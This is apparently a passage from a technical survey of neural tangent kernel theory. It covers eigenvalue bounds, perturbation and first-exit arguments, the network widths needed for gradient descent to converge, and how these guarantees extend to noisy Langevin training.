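The upper bound holds because the squared smallest singular value cannot exceed the squared length of any row. Under He initialization, which sets β_l² = 2/m_{l−1}, every row has squared length about m_k, so σ_min(Φ_k)² lies between a small constant times m_k and about m_k. The bounds are tight in the sense that their ratio does not grow with N, d or the widths, but the constants are unspecified and the lower one can be tiny, as a_r shows.

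From one layer to the next, the proof tracks only the row norms and the rate at which features vary, so it doesn't require Φ_{k−1} to have full rank. If layer k−1 has fewer than N neurons, then σ_min(Φ_{k−1}) = 0, but layer k can still raise the rank to N, as the first layer does for raw inputs of dimension d < N.

The lower and upper bounds on the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK have the same order if the layer after the wide one has the smallest weight variance. He initialization ensures this when the wide layer is the widest. In an experiment with L = 3 and a first layer of 8N neurons, Nguyen and colleagues found that the smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with N, as the theorem predicts.

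A full-rank Jacobian also shows that such networks can fit any labels y. If J has rank N at weights W, some direction V in weight space satisfies JV = y. The difference quotient (f(W + εV) − f(W))/ε then tends to y as ε shrinks. This quotient is the output of a network of the same depth with twice as many neurons in each hidden layer.

### Arbitrary inputs on a sphere

Nguyen and colleagues' failure probability contains N exp(−cd), so d has to grow at least like log N. Karhadkar and colleagues need neither this condition nor random data. Their proof assumes only ReLU neurons, unit-length inputs in at least three dimensions, and a positive separation angle.

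They begin with the two-layer network. By Schur's inequality it is enough to bound the average kernel of the step function. For a unit vector u with N coordinates, uᵀKu is the mean square, over random weights w, of

g(w) = u_1 σ′(w · x_1) + … + u_N σ′(w · x_N)

The step function depends only on the direction of w, so we can take w to be uniform on the unit sphere. The function g(w) sums the weights u_i of the points x_i in the hemisphere around w, so the map from the weighted points to g is the hemisphere transform. The question is how small this transform can make a combination of N separated points.

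Spherical harmonics, the polynomials on the sphere that also appeared in Mao and Xu's proof, are eigenfunctions of this transform. Choose H orthonormal harmonics h_1, …, h_H with transform eigenvalues κ_1, …, κ_H. Projecting g onto them can only reduce its mean square, so

uᵀKu ≥ Σ_a κ_a² (u_1 h_a(x_1) + … + u_N h_a(x_N))² ≥ (min_a κ_a²) ‖Du‖²

where D is the H by N matrix with entries h_a(x_i). Everything random has now disappeared, and D depends only on the positions of the inputs.

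If we take all spherical harmonics of the same parity up to some degree, the addition formula turns each entry of DᵀD into a polynomial in the cosine of the angle between two inputs. This polynomial equals H when the inputs coincide and is much smaller when they are well separated. Karhadkar and colleagues show that σ_min(D)² ≥ H/2 once H exceeds a threshold that depends on the separation and the dimension. The number of inputs does not appear in the threshold because the separation already limits how many fit on the sphere.

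Including more harmonics makes D better conditioned but brings in smaller eigenvalues κ_a. Balancing the two gives a lower bound of order θ²/d³ for the step function and θ⁴/d³ for ReLU, up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound comes from the two closest inputs, x_i and x_k. The smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is at most half the squared distance between their gradients, and with high probability this bound is at most of order ‖x_i − x_k‖.

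For N inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere, the smallest distance is typically of order N^(−2/(d−1)). By the theorem, the smallest eigenvalue then lies between N^(−4/(d−1)) and N^(−2/(d−1)), up to logarithms, once md exceeds N^(1+4/(d−1)) by logarithmic factors. In three dimensions, this range is N⁻² to N⁻¹. Both bounds become constant when d is at least of order log N. For smaller d the eigenvalue tends to zero, so the condition on d in the earlier theorems was necessary for a constant bound. Song's later lower bound of order θ/√(log N) shows that the true value is at the upper end of the range, up to logarithms.

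For deep networks, Karhadkar and colleagues keep only the term of JJᵀ that contains the first hidden layer's features, Φ_1. They therefore need a first layer of width of order N, later layers that never widen, and a last hidden layer with a width of at least order 2^L log(NL/δ). Keeping only this term also leads to the weaker power θ⁴, because Φ_1 contains ReLU activations, whose kernel is worse conditioned than that of their derivatives. Using Becchetti and colleagues' bound for the ReLU kernel instead would improve θ⁴/d³ to θ³/(log N)^(3/2), though this is not a published result. The upper bound for deep networks is of order L and does not involve the separation, so it does not show how inputs that are close together affect the NTK.

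### A failure probability that shrinks exponentially with width

Tsipory and colleagues needed a bound for deep networks with smooth activations that fails with very small probability. Their analysis of noisy training bounds the probability of a bad event at any later time by its probability at initialization raised to a power well below 1, so the initial probability has to be extremely small. Banerjee and colleagues' theorem came closest, but its failure probability falls only as 1/m. Tsipory and colleagues tightened that proof and extended it to general scalings of weights and outputs.

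Their lemma covers networks of fixed depth with equal hidden widths m. The activation is bounded, has bounded first and second derivatives, and is zero at zero, as tanh is. All inputs have the same length, and the initial variances keep the typical size of the activations constant from layer to layer. The data enter only through λ₀, the smallest eigenvalue of the first layer's average kernel. If

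m ≥ C (N/λ₀) log(N/λ₀) log N

then the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK is at least c s² mλ₀, where s is the factor that multiplies the network's output, with a failure probability of at most

exp( −c′ m / ((N/λ₀) log(N/λ₀)) )

At the smallest width the lemma allows, this probability is only a negative power of N, but it falls quickly at larger widths. Doubling m squares this bound, whereas it would only halve a bound of order 1/m.

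The exponent has the form we get by fixing the width in the truncated Chernoff bound and solving for δ. The rate N/λ₀ is the ratio of a column's squared length to the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel, and the extra logarithm comes from truncation, as usual. The lemma does not use the parameter count md. It requires every hidden layer to have width at least of order N, whereas Nguyen and colleagues require this of one layer, but it allows any fixed inputs with λ₀ > 0.

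## How proofs keep the matrix well conditioned while the weights move a little

The bounds so far apply at initialization. Once gradient flow moves the hidden weights, Φ and the Jacobian change, and concentration inequalities don't limit that change. Proofs for the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their initial values, bound both how much the matrix can change when the weights move a given distance and how far the weights move as the loss goes to zero.

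### Weyl's inequality

By Weyl's inequality, no singular value of a matrix changes by more than the operator norm of the change in the matrix. For the smallest singular value the proof takes one line. Write Φ₀ and W₀ for the features and the hidden weights at initialization. For every unit vector u,

‖Φᵀu‖ ≥ ‖Φ₀ᵀu‖ − ‖(Φ − Φ₀)ᵀu‖ ≥ σ_min(Φ₀) − ‖Φ − Φ₀‖

Suppose the activation is L-Lipschitz, meaning that |σ(s) − σ(t)| ≤ L|s − t|. ReLU and tanh have L = 1. Let W be the m by d matrix with rows w_j. The entry of Φ for input i and neuron j then changes by at most L times |(w_j − w_j(0)) · x_i|, which is an entry of (W − W₀)Xᵀ. Summing the squares of all entries gives a bound in the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F, the square root of that sum, which is never smaller than the operator norm. With features scaled by 1/√m,

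‖Φ − Φ₀‖/√m ≤ L‖X‖ ‖W − W₀‖_F / √m

Suppose a concentration bound has already given σ_min(Φ₀)² ≥ mλ₀/2. Then σ_min(Φ) stays above half of √(mλ₀/2) as long as

‖W − W₀‖_F ≤ ρ, with ρ = √(mλ₀/8) / (L‖X‖)

The permitted distance ρ and the length of W₀, which is about √(md), both grow like √m, so the permitted relative change is the same at every width. It is only about 0.04 percent for tanh neurons and the earlier data set of 10,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions. Extra width helps because fitting the labels then requires a smaller relative change.

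### How far gradient flow travels

Take a network with output Φa/√m, train both layers on the loss ½‖r‖², and let θ stand for all the parameters together. Gradient flow obeys dθ/dt = −Jᵀr and dr/dt = −JJᵀr, where J is the Jacobian including the factor 1/√m. Suppose that σ_min(J) ≥ s along the whole path. Then

d‖r‖/dt = −‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖ ≤ −s‖Jᵀr‖

The factor ‖Jᵀr‖ is the speed at which the parameters move, so integrating over time gives

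‖r(t)‖ + s · (length of the path up to time t) ≤ ‖r(0)‖

The parameters therefore cannot move farther than ‖r(0)‖/s. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove a bound of this form for gradient descent with finite steps. In their setting the path length is of order √N, far less than the norm of the initial weights, which is of order √(md).

A more obvious estimate gives a bound that is larger than the first by a factor of the condition number ‖J‖/s. The speed is at most ‖J‖‖r‖ and the residual decays like exp(−s²t), so the distance is at most ‖J‖‖r(0)‖/s². *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) uses a path bound of this kind, with the largest singular value of the initial Jacobian in place of ‖J‖ and the smallest in place of s.

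### The circular argument and the first exit

The weights move only a little if the matrix stays well conditioned, but the proof that it does assumes that the weights move only a little. Proofs usually avoid this circularity by considering the first time either property could fail.

The output-weight columns of J are Φ/√m, so σ_min(J) ≥ σ_min(Φ)/√m. Set s = √(λ₀/8) and suppose the layer is wide enough that ‖r(0)‖/s < ρ. Let T be the first time at which ‖W − W₀‖_F reaches ρ. Up to T the perturbation bound holds, so σ_min(J) ≥ s, and the path bound then implies that the weights have moved at most ‖r(0)‖/s, which is less than ρ. This contradicts the definition of T, so the weights never move as far as ρ, and the residual decays at a rate of at least λ₀/8 for all time. The path must be continuous, because weights that could jump might land beyond ρ without passing through it.

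Written out, the condition ‖r(0)‖/s < ρ is

m > 64 L²‖X‖²‖r(0)‖² / λ₀²

If the output weights start at zero and the labels are +1 and −1, then ‖r(0)‖² = N. For the tanh example, with ‖X‖² ≈ 17.3 and λ₀ ≈ 0.027, the condition requires about 15 billion neurons. The matrix Chernoff bound required 40 million for the concentration step on the same data. In general the two widths differ by a factor of order ‖X‖²/λ₀, up to logarithms, so on these data the training step determines the required width.

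Larger initial weights can replace width. For ReLU, multiplying W₀ by b multiplies λ₀ by b² and divides the required width by b⁴. If b is large enough, the only remaining condition is that Φ₀ has rank N. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) uses this to show that a last hidden layer of width N is enough for global convergence in deep ReLU networks if gradient descent starts from suitably scaled weights, with the output weights at zero.

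Gradient descent takes finite steps, so Nguyen replaces the first-exit argument with induction over the steps. The induction maintains three statements: the norms of the weight matrices stay below fixed limits, the smallest singular value of the last hidden layer's features is at least half its initial value, and the loss has shrunk geometrically. If these hold up to step k, the geometric decay bounds the total movement of the weights by a convergent sum, which gives the first two statements at step k + 1. Expanding the loss directly gives the third. The earlier *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) had proved that one layer of width N suffices for smooth activations. It left ReLU open because the derivative of ReLU is not Lipschitz and can be zero. Nguyen avoids both problems by using only the output layer's part of the NTK, which does not involve the derivative.

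Ordinary random weights require a wider network. Under LeCun's initialization, where each weight has variance one over the number of inputs to its layer, Nguyen's conditions require a width of order N² for two layers. For deeper networks, they require a width of order N³ times the cube of the largest of the other widths and the input dimension, and the output weights must have an even smaller variance. The N² for two layers comes from requiring the vector of output weights to move by at most 1. The first-exit argument above does not need that restriction, since Φ does not depend on the output weights, and it gives a width of order N²/(dλ₀²) for inputs spread over all directions.

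### Counting the neurons that can flip

Many of the early proofs fix the output weights at +1 and −1 and train only the hidden layer, so only the hidden-weight part of the NTK remains:

H = (1/m) Φ′Φ′ᵀ ∘ XXᵀ

For ReLU, even a tiny movement of a weight vector can switch an entry of Φ′ between 0 and 1, so the perturbation bound cannot use a Lipschitz constant. The proofs instead count the entries that switch.

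If the inputs have length one and w_j moves by at most R, the sign of w_j · x_i can change only if |w_j(0) · x_i| ≤ R. Since w_j(0) · x_i is a standard Gaussian, whose density is at most 1/√(2π), this inequality holds with probability at most 2R/√(2π) = R√(2/π). The inequality depends only on the initial weights, so the bound applies however the neurons move within distance R.

The entry of H for inputs i and k changes by at most the fraction of neurons that can flip on at least one of the two inputs, which is about 1.6R on average. *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Song and Yang, 2019) applies the scalar Bernstein inequality to each entry. With probability at least 1 − N² exp(−mR/10), every entry changes by at most 3R, so H changes by at most 3NR in Frobenius norm. (The paper's lemma states 2NR, but the steps of its proof give 3NR.) For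 this bound to guarantee that the smallest eigenvalue of H falls by at most λ_J/4, where λ_J is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of H, the radius must satisfy R ≤ λ_J/(12N).

The actual movement comes from the gradient. Neuron j moves at a speed of at most √N‖r‖/√m. If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ_J/2, the residual decays like exp(−λ_J t/2), and the total movement of any neuron is at most

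2√N ‖r(0)‖ / (λ_J √m)

The same circularity appears, and the first-exit argument removes it once this number is below R. When ‖r(0)‖² is of order N, this requires m of order N⁴/λ_J⁴. On the 10,000 random inputs, where λ_J ≈ 0.21, R is about 2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with a weight vector length of 32, and the condition requires about 3 × 10²¹ neurons.

### How the required width fell

Du and colleagues used the same proof structure in 2018, but with Markov's inequality where Song and Yang used Bernstein's. Applying Markov's inequality to the sum of all N² entry changes requires R to be at most of order δλ_J/N², where δ is the failure probability. Applying it to the initial residual allows ‖r(0)‖² to be as large as N/δ. Together these give a width of order N⁶/(λ_J⁴δ³), although the concentration step needed only N² log(N/δ)/λ_J². Song and Yang reduced the overall width requirement to N⁴/λ_J⁴, with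 a logarithmic dependence on δ, and assumed only λ_J > 0 about the data.

With more assumptions, they proved that a smaller width is enough. Let α bound the operator norm of one neuron's centred contribution to H, and suppose that |x_i · x_k| ≤ τ/√N for all pairs of inputs. A matrix concentration inequality then gives a width of order N²α(α + τ²)/λ_J⁴. They call the inequality matrix Chernoff, although it is two-sided and has a variance term, like matrix Bernstein. The width is often quoted as N², but α and τ stay constant only if the inputs are nearly orthogonal, which for random inputs means d of order N.

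Oymak and Soltanolkotabi bounded the movement of all neurons together instead of bounding each one separately. For random inputs on a sphere, this gave the condition md ≥ CN² for smooth activations and √(md) ≥ CN²/d for ReLU.

Applying Weyl's inequality to the Jacobian gives the same two requirements. For a smooth activation whose derivative is B-Lipschitz, J changes by at most B‖X‖‖W − W₀‖_F/√m. This has the same form as the bound for Φ, so the required width is again of order N²/d. For ReLU, if F is the largest fraction of neurons that flip on any single input, then ‖J − J₀‖² ≤ F‖X‖². If the neurons together move a distance D, at most D²/R² of them move farther than R, and a fraction of about R of the others can flip. Choosing R to balance the two groups gives F of order (D²/m)^(1/3), where the cube root arises because the derivative of ReLU jumps. With D² of order N and ‖X‖² of order N/d,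 keeping F‖X‖² below a constant requires m of order N⁴/d³.

These theorems hold except with a probability of order 1/N, which extra width does not reduce. Song and colleagues proved a result for training both layers in which this probability is exponentially small in the width, and for smooth activations they lowered the number of parameters required to about N^(3/2). Their proof requires the initial loss to be small compared with μ⁶/(β²ν²), where μ and ν are the smallest and largest singular values of the initial Jacobian and β is its Lipschitz constant. They meet this condition by choosing the scale of each layer's initial weights.

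Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, restated the earlier results for one common setting, with ReLU, squared loss, inputs uniform on the sphere, and N larger than d but at most polynomial in it. He then improved the requirement to the larger of N and (N/d)⁴, up to logarithms, both when only the hidden layer learns and when the two layers learn at the same rate. The improvement comes from treating spread-out and concentrated flips separately. Flips spread over many inputs have to be numerous in total, while flips concentrated on a small set of inputs involve only the corresponding rows of X, whose operator norm is smaller than ‖X‖. The proof also needs H to stay well conditioned after any small set of neurons is removed, a step Razborov found surprisingly difficult.

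The table gives the order of the width in this setting, without constants or logarithms, and its value for 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions. The entries for Du and colleagues and for Song and Yang follow Razborov's translation.

| Result | Layers trained | Activation | Width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | hidden | ReLU | N⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang | hidden | ReLU | N⁴/d² | 10¹⁰ |
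| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | hidden | ReLU | N⁴/d³ | 10⁷ |
| Nguyen | both | ReLU | N² | 10⁸ |
| Razborov | hidden, or both at equal rates | ReLU | N or (N/d)⁴, whichever is larger | 10⁴ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | hidden | smooth | N²/d | 10⁵ |
| Song and colleagues | both | smooth | N^(3/2)/d, so at most N once d ≥ √N | at most 10⁴ |

Song and Yang recorded two conjectures of Yin Tat Lee. The first is that a width of N up to logarithms is enough for ReLU, and the second is that md of order N is enough. Razborov's bound establishes the first for random inputs with d at least of order N^(3/4). The second remains open, although his experiments on synthetic data suggest that gradient descent converges almost up to that limit. For gradient flow on both layers, the activation argument's width of N²/d improves on (N/d)⁴ when N exceeds d^(3/2).

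The required width is much larger for arbitrary separated inputs. With Zhao Song's bound for λ_J, which is of order θ/√(log N), the width N⁴/λ_J⁴ becomes N⁴ log² N/θ⁴. If the output weights are also trained, the activation argument needs a width of at most 64N²/λ₀², or about N² log³ N/θ⁶ with the ReLU bound for λ₀. This second width is smaller only when θ is larger than roughly 1/N.

Much narrower networks are enough in two special cases. The first is when d is of order N², where *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) proves that gradient flow reaches zero loss with order log N neurons. Φ then has rank far below N, but the Jacobian has md columns, and inputs in such high dimension barely affect one another. Some dependence on log N is unavoidable with random weights, since an input has no active neuron with probability 2^(−m). The second case is classification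 with the logistic loss, where Ji and Telgarsky proved that a width polylogarithmic in N is enough for two layers. According to *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025), their method relies on the homogeneity of two-layer networks, which deep networks lack. Their bound depends on the margin with which the limiting kernel separates the classes, not on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue.

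He follows the activation matrix instead of the NTK because, he argues, it changes less during training.

### The drift condition in a machine-checked proof

Zhu's Lean theorem for two-layer networks shows that gradient flow exists, is unique, and satisfies ‖r(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² exp(−λ₀t/2), where λ₀ is now the smallest eigenvalue of the full average NTK. The version first submitted for review assumed the bound on each neuron's movement. The final version proves it with a first-exit argument, so Lean also checks the circular step. Proving that the flow exists, which informal proofs usually assume, requires the same bound. Zhu constructs the flow inside a ball around the initial weights and then shows that it never leaves that ball.

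The drift condition, which keeps the kernel near its initial value, requires 2.5 to 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons with 16 inputs, while concentration requires about 2 × 10⁸. With 32 inputs, the drift condition requires 1.0 to 5.5 × 10¹⁶ neurons and concentration requires 3.9 to 9.0 × 10⁸. For labels of constant size, the number of neurons the drift condition requires is of order N⁴/λ₀⁴, the square of the order for concentration.

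Zhu's definitions show where the powers come from. For tanh, inputs of length one and labels of +1 and −1:

- each neuron moves at most 12N/(λ₀√m)
- each entry of the kernel changes by at most 14 times that distance
- the N by N kernel changes in operator norm by at most N times the change in an entry
- this change must stay below λ₀/4

Multiplying out gives √m > 672N²/λ₀², or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ neurons for 16 inputs and λ₀ = 0.057. The concentration error is of order N/√m, up to a logarithm, and the drift is of order N²/(λ₀√m). The extra factor N/λ₀ arises because the weights move for a time of order 1/λ₀, driven by all N residuals. Since both errors fall like 1/√m, this factor is squared in the required width.

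Most of this cost comes from bounding every neuron and every entry separately. In the Euclidean norm, the Jacobian of the same tanh network changes by at most 1.62‖X‖D/√m when the parameters move a total distance D. Combining this with the path bound and the first-exit argument, and assuming that the initial NTK has a smallest eigenvalue of at least λ₀/2, gives

m > 168 ‖X‖²‖y‖² / λ₀²

Since ‖X‖² is at most 16, about 13 million neurons suffice here, about 200 million times fewer, but the guaranteed decay rate for ‖r‖² is λ₀/4 instead of λ₀/2. This is a direct calculation that Lean has not checked. Controlling drift still takes more neurons than the concentration step, for which the Chernoff bound requires only about 66,000 on these data.

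Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, assume an intermediate width condition for smooth activations and Gaussian output weights. The condition explicitly compares the drift with λ₀ and requires a width of order N³ log m/λ₀², or a few billion neurons for the same 16 inputs.

### The norm on the parameters

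Lazy training implies more than convergence. If the weights barely move, the network's output stays close to its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion around θ₀. The error at an input x is at most

½ · (largest norm of the second derivative of f along the way) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

This holds for any norm on the parameters, provided the same norm measures both the second derivative and the movement. Zhu shows how much the choice of norm matters.

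In the sup norm, the size of θ is the largest |a_j| or ‖w_j‖ over all neurons. The second derivative contains the mixed term

(2/√m) Σ_j δa_j σ′(w_j · x) (δw_j · x)

where δa_j and δw_j are the changes in neuron j's weights. A perturbation of sup norm 1 can change every neuron by 1 at once. With w_j = 0, δa_j = 1, δw_j = x/‖x‖ and tanh neurons, every summand equals ‖x‖, and the term is 2√m‖x‖. The second derivative therefore grows like √m. Paired with a movement bound of order one, the error estimate also grows like √m, and it becomes useless just where the theory should be most accurate.

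In the Euclidean norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the same term by (2/√m)‖δa‖‖δW‖_F‖x‖, which is at most ‖x‖/√m for a perturbation of length 1. The total movement has a bound that does not depend on the width, so the linearisation error is of order 1/√m. Zhu has proved this version in Lean, assuming that the residual decays. It is not yet connected to the main theorem, because that theorem uses the sup norm.

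The obstruction in the sup norm is weaker than it looks, because Zhu's theorem shows that each neuron moves only 12N/(λ₀√m), so the sup-norm distance also shrinks with the width. The square of that distance times √m is again of order 1/√m. The sup-norm estimate depends less favorably on the data, however, since it scales with N²/λ₀² while the Euclidean one scales with N/λ₀.

In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) study deep networks with smooth activations. Within any fixed Euclidean distance of the initial weights, the second derivative of the network with respect to its weights is at most of order (log m)^c/√m, where the constant c depends on the architecture. If the weights stay that close, the network differs from its linearisation by at most the same order at every input throughout training.

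For the squared loss, the path bound keeps the weights within that distance. It can't do so for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, when each label puts all its probability on one class. The loss then reaches its minimum only as the outputs go to infinity, and the weights leave every fixed ball. Plenk and colleagues restore the lazy regime either by giving every class a positive target probability, as label smoothing does, or by adding a penalty (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss. Gradient flow never increases the penalised loss and cross-entropy is never negative, so the penalty keeps the weights within √(2C₀/β) of their start, where C₀ is the initial loss. This bound does not involve the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel, which removes the circularity. But with the penalty, the network no longer fits the labels exactly.

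## Bounds that survive when the weights move far

The first-exit argument controls the feature matrix only while the weights stay inside a small ball around their initial values, and ordinary training can quickly move them out of it. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero even when the network already fits the labels, and gradient noise makes the weights wander.

The weights also leave the ball when a network learns features. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies labels that depend on the input only through a few directions. Within a constant number of gradient steps, the hidden weights align with some of these directions, and this alignment does not vanish as d grows. A random weight vector has a correlation of only about 1/√d with any fixed direction, so the weights must move by a constant fraction of their length.

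The weights can move far while Φ stays well conditioned. If we redraw all the hidden weights from the same distribution, the new weight matrix lies about √2 times its own norm from the old one, but Φ is as likely to be well conditioned as before. Alignment of the weight vectors is more dangerous. If all the weight vectors of a ReLU layer lie on one line through the origin, every column of Φ is a multiple of one of two vectors, so the rank is at most 2 at any width. A useful bound therefore has to depend on something other than distance from initialization.

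### Comparing probabilities instead of weights

Tsipory and colleagues study Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise and weight decay to gradient flow:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt − (1/β) Λθ dt + √(2/β) dB

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L = ‖r‖²/(2N) is the loss, and B is Brownian motion. A larger inverse temperature β means less noise. The parameters start from a Gaussian distribution p_0 with covariance Λ⁻¹, and the weight decay uses the same matrix Λ. If the loss were zero everywhere, decay and noise would balance, so the distribution of the weights would remain p_0 even as the weights gradually lost their dependence on their starting values. Every bound at initialization would therefore continue to hold.

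The loss tilts this balance. The distribution p_t at time t now tends to p_∞ = e^(−βL) p_0 / Z, where Z is a normalising constant. Suppose for the moment that the loss can never exceed some number L_max. Then p_0 = Z e^(βL) p_∞ is at most Z e^(βL_max) p_∞. Running the dynamics preserves inequalities between distributions and leaves p_∞ unchanged, so p_t is also at most Z e^(βL_max) p_∞. Since p_∞ is at most p_0/Z, the constant Z cancels, and for every event E

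P_t(E) ≤ e^(βL_max) P_0(E)

An event that is rare enough at initialization therefore stays rare at any later time, wherever the weights have gone. Take E to be the event that σ_min(Φ)² falls below mλ₀/2. For an activation bounded by B_σ, matrix Chernoff gives P_0(E) ≤ N exp(−mλ₀/(8B_σ²N)), so at any fixed time the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (8B_σ²N/λ₀) (βL_max + log(N/δ))

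The only change from the width at initialization is the extra term βL_max. This is a direct calculation, not a published result. For the 10,000 random inputs and tanh neurons, taking β = N/λ₀ and L_max = 1 gives about a trillion neurons, roughly 70 times the width from the small-movement argument.

Real networks have no largest loss, because Gaussian output weights can be arbitrarily long. Tsipory and colleagues' change-of-measure inequality needs only an exponential moment of the loss. For every nonnegative function g of the parameters and every α > 1,

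E_t[g] ≤ (E_0[e^(2(α−1)βL)])^(1/(2α)) · (E_0[g^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α)

where E_t and E_0 are expectations under p_t and p_0. The proof replaces the largest value of the ratio p_t/p_0 by an average of its powers, called the Rényi divergence. The divergence of p_t from p_∞ never increases, because applying the same random dynamics to two distributions can only make them harder to tell apart. This is a form of the second law of thermodynamics. The proof then writes p_t/p_0 as the product of p_t/p_∞ and p_∞/p_0 and separates the factors by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second law bounds the first factor by its value at time zero, the second is e^(−βL)/Z, and Z cancels as before. Hölder's inequality turns the result into a bound on expectations.

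The first factor on the right is finite only if α − 1 is at most of order 1/β, because the loss at initialization is roughly the square of a Gaussian. If g is 1 on a bad event E and 0 elsewhere, the inequality then becomes

P_t(E) ≤ η P_0(E)^(1/(cβ))

with constants η and c. The small exponent explains why the initial failure probability has to be so low. Take β = 1,000 and, for illustration, η = c = 1. A failure probability of one in a million at the start gives a bound of 0.986 at time t, which is useless. Guaranteeing one percent at time t requires 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ at the start. The exponentially small failure probability in Tsipory and colleagues' tangent-kernel bound can deliver this. Raising that probability to the power 1/(cβ) leaves a small number once m exceeds βN/λ₀ by logarithmic factors.

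### What the noise costs

For one hidden layer under standard parameterization (no scaling factors, hidden weights of variance about 1/d and output weights of variance 1/m), the theorem requires β to be at least of order N and m at least of order βN, up to logarithms, treating λ₀ as a constant. The activation must be smooth and bounded. The expected loss then satisfies

E[L(t)] ≤ (E[L(0)] − L_∞) exp(−c mλ₀t/N) + L_∞

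and the floor L_∞ is of order N/β, plus a term β exp(−c′m/(βN log N)) that disappears in very wide layers.

The floor N/β comes from a balance between two rates. Noise adds about tr(JJᵀ)/(βN) to the rate of change of the expected loss, where J is the Jacobian. This is of order m/β when m is at least d, because the trace is then of order Nm. The gradient reduces the loss at a rate of at least order (mλ₀/N)L. The two rates are equal when L is of order N/(βλ₀). The width m cancels, so a wider layer trains faster but does not lower this part of the floor. Lowering it requires less noise, meaning a larger β, and the probability argument then requires a wider layer. With 1,000 inputs, a target loss of 0.01 requires β of order 10⁵ and m of order 10⁸.

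Reaching a fixed small loss takes m of order N² for one hidden layer and N³ for deeper networks. Proofs without noise need less. Tsipory and colleagues note that Song and colleagues' count of N^(3/2) parameters assumes bounded output weights and rises to N^(5/3) without this assumption. They consider the gap for shallow networks intrinsic to their own method.

The condition on β is harder to avoid. For the same kind of noisy training, a generalization bound by Harel and colleagues limits the gap between test and training loss to about √(β/N) when the initial loss is of order one. If β grew more slowly than N, this gap would vanish. A guarantee of low training loss would then imply low test loss even for random labels, which is impossible. Any theorem that guarantees low training loss with β far below N must therefore restrict the labels.

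In return, the convergence rate does not depend on the noise. Most earlier analyses of Langevin dynamics bound how fast p_t approaches p_∞, and their rates can fall exponentially as β grows. For one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues also reach zero loss by switching the noise off after a time of order N/(mλ₀), up to logarithms, then continuing with gradient flow. If d is much smaller than √N, this succeeds with probability tending to one for β of order N and m of order N², up to logarithms. The proof applies Song and colleagues' small-movement argument to the weights at the time the noise is switched off instead of to the initial weights.

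### The Langevin experiments

The experiments used ten images of handwritten digits, each with 64 pixels, and a tanh network with one hidden layer of 160,000 neurons and ten outputs. Tsipory and colleagues chose that width to satisfy the theorem's condition up to constants. They trained the network with β equal to 10N, 50N and 100N, and also without noise, using five random seeds for each setting.

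Under noisy training, the direction of the Jacobian changed substantially. The training loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β, as the theory predicts. The smallest eigenvalue of ΦΦᵀ stayed away from zero throughout, at a level that depended mainly on which ten images the seed had selected. In a network with three hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, the Jacobian's direction changed much faster, and the other results were similar.

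The Jacobian result is evidence against lazy training, but not clear-cut. The weights of the network and of its linearization, trained with the same noise, differed by a cosine distance of only about 10⁻⁶, yet for large enough noise the network reached a lower loss. The eigenvalue measurement is a weak test of the theorem because, with 16,000 neurons per input, Φ should be well conditioned for almost any weights that are not strongly aligned. An experiment with m closer to N would be a stronger test.

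### Keeping the distribution of neurons in place

Bounds can also allow large weight movements by using the symmetry between neurons. Swapping the weights of two neurons, including their output weights, changes the parameters but not ΦΦᵀ or the tangent kernel. These matrices depend only on the distribution of the neurons' weights, so the bounds survive if that distribution stays close to its initial form.

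Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*, carry this out for infinitely wide networks with smooth bounded activations, trained by noisy gradient descent with weight decay. The network's output is (A/m) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j · x), where A is a scaling factor. Setting A = √m gives the tangent-kernel scaling, and A = 1 gives the mean-field scaling, in which the output is an average over neurons. The paper measures closeness by the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root mean square distance that neurons must move to turn one distribution into the other.

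Let λ₀ now be the smallest eigenvalue of the average tangent kernel at initialization, assumed to be positive. Each entry of the kernel changes by at most a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the current and initial distributions, so the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 within a radius of order λ₀/(N√d). The loss falls while the distribution stays within this radius. Training never increases the sum of the loss and a multiple of the relative entropy between the current and initial distributions, so the entropy has a bound that does not grow with time. Because the initial distribution is Gaussian, Talagrand's inequality turns this into a bound on the Wasserstein distance, which shows that the distribution never leaves the radius.

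The final step repeats the first-exit argument, with the neurons' distribution in place of their weights. This requires A to be at least of order dN²/λ₀². If we read A as √m, this corresponds to a width of order d²N⁴/λ₀⁴, although the theorem covers only infinite width.

Individual neurons can therefore move far, and weight decay no longer breaks the proof. But the distribution barely changes, so the layer as a whole learns almost no new features. More noise weakens the entropy bound and raises the loss floor, whereas in Tsipory and colleagues' finite-width proof it tightens the control over rare events. Tsipory and colleagues add that the constants in existing methods for extending mean-field results to finite width may depend on A, so a finite-width version does not follow directly.

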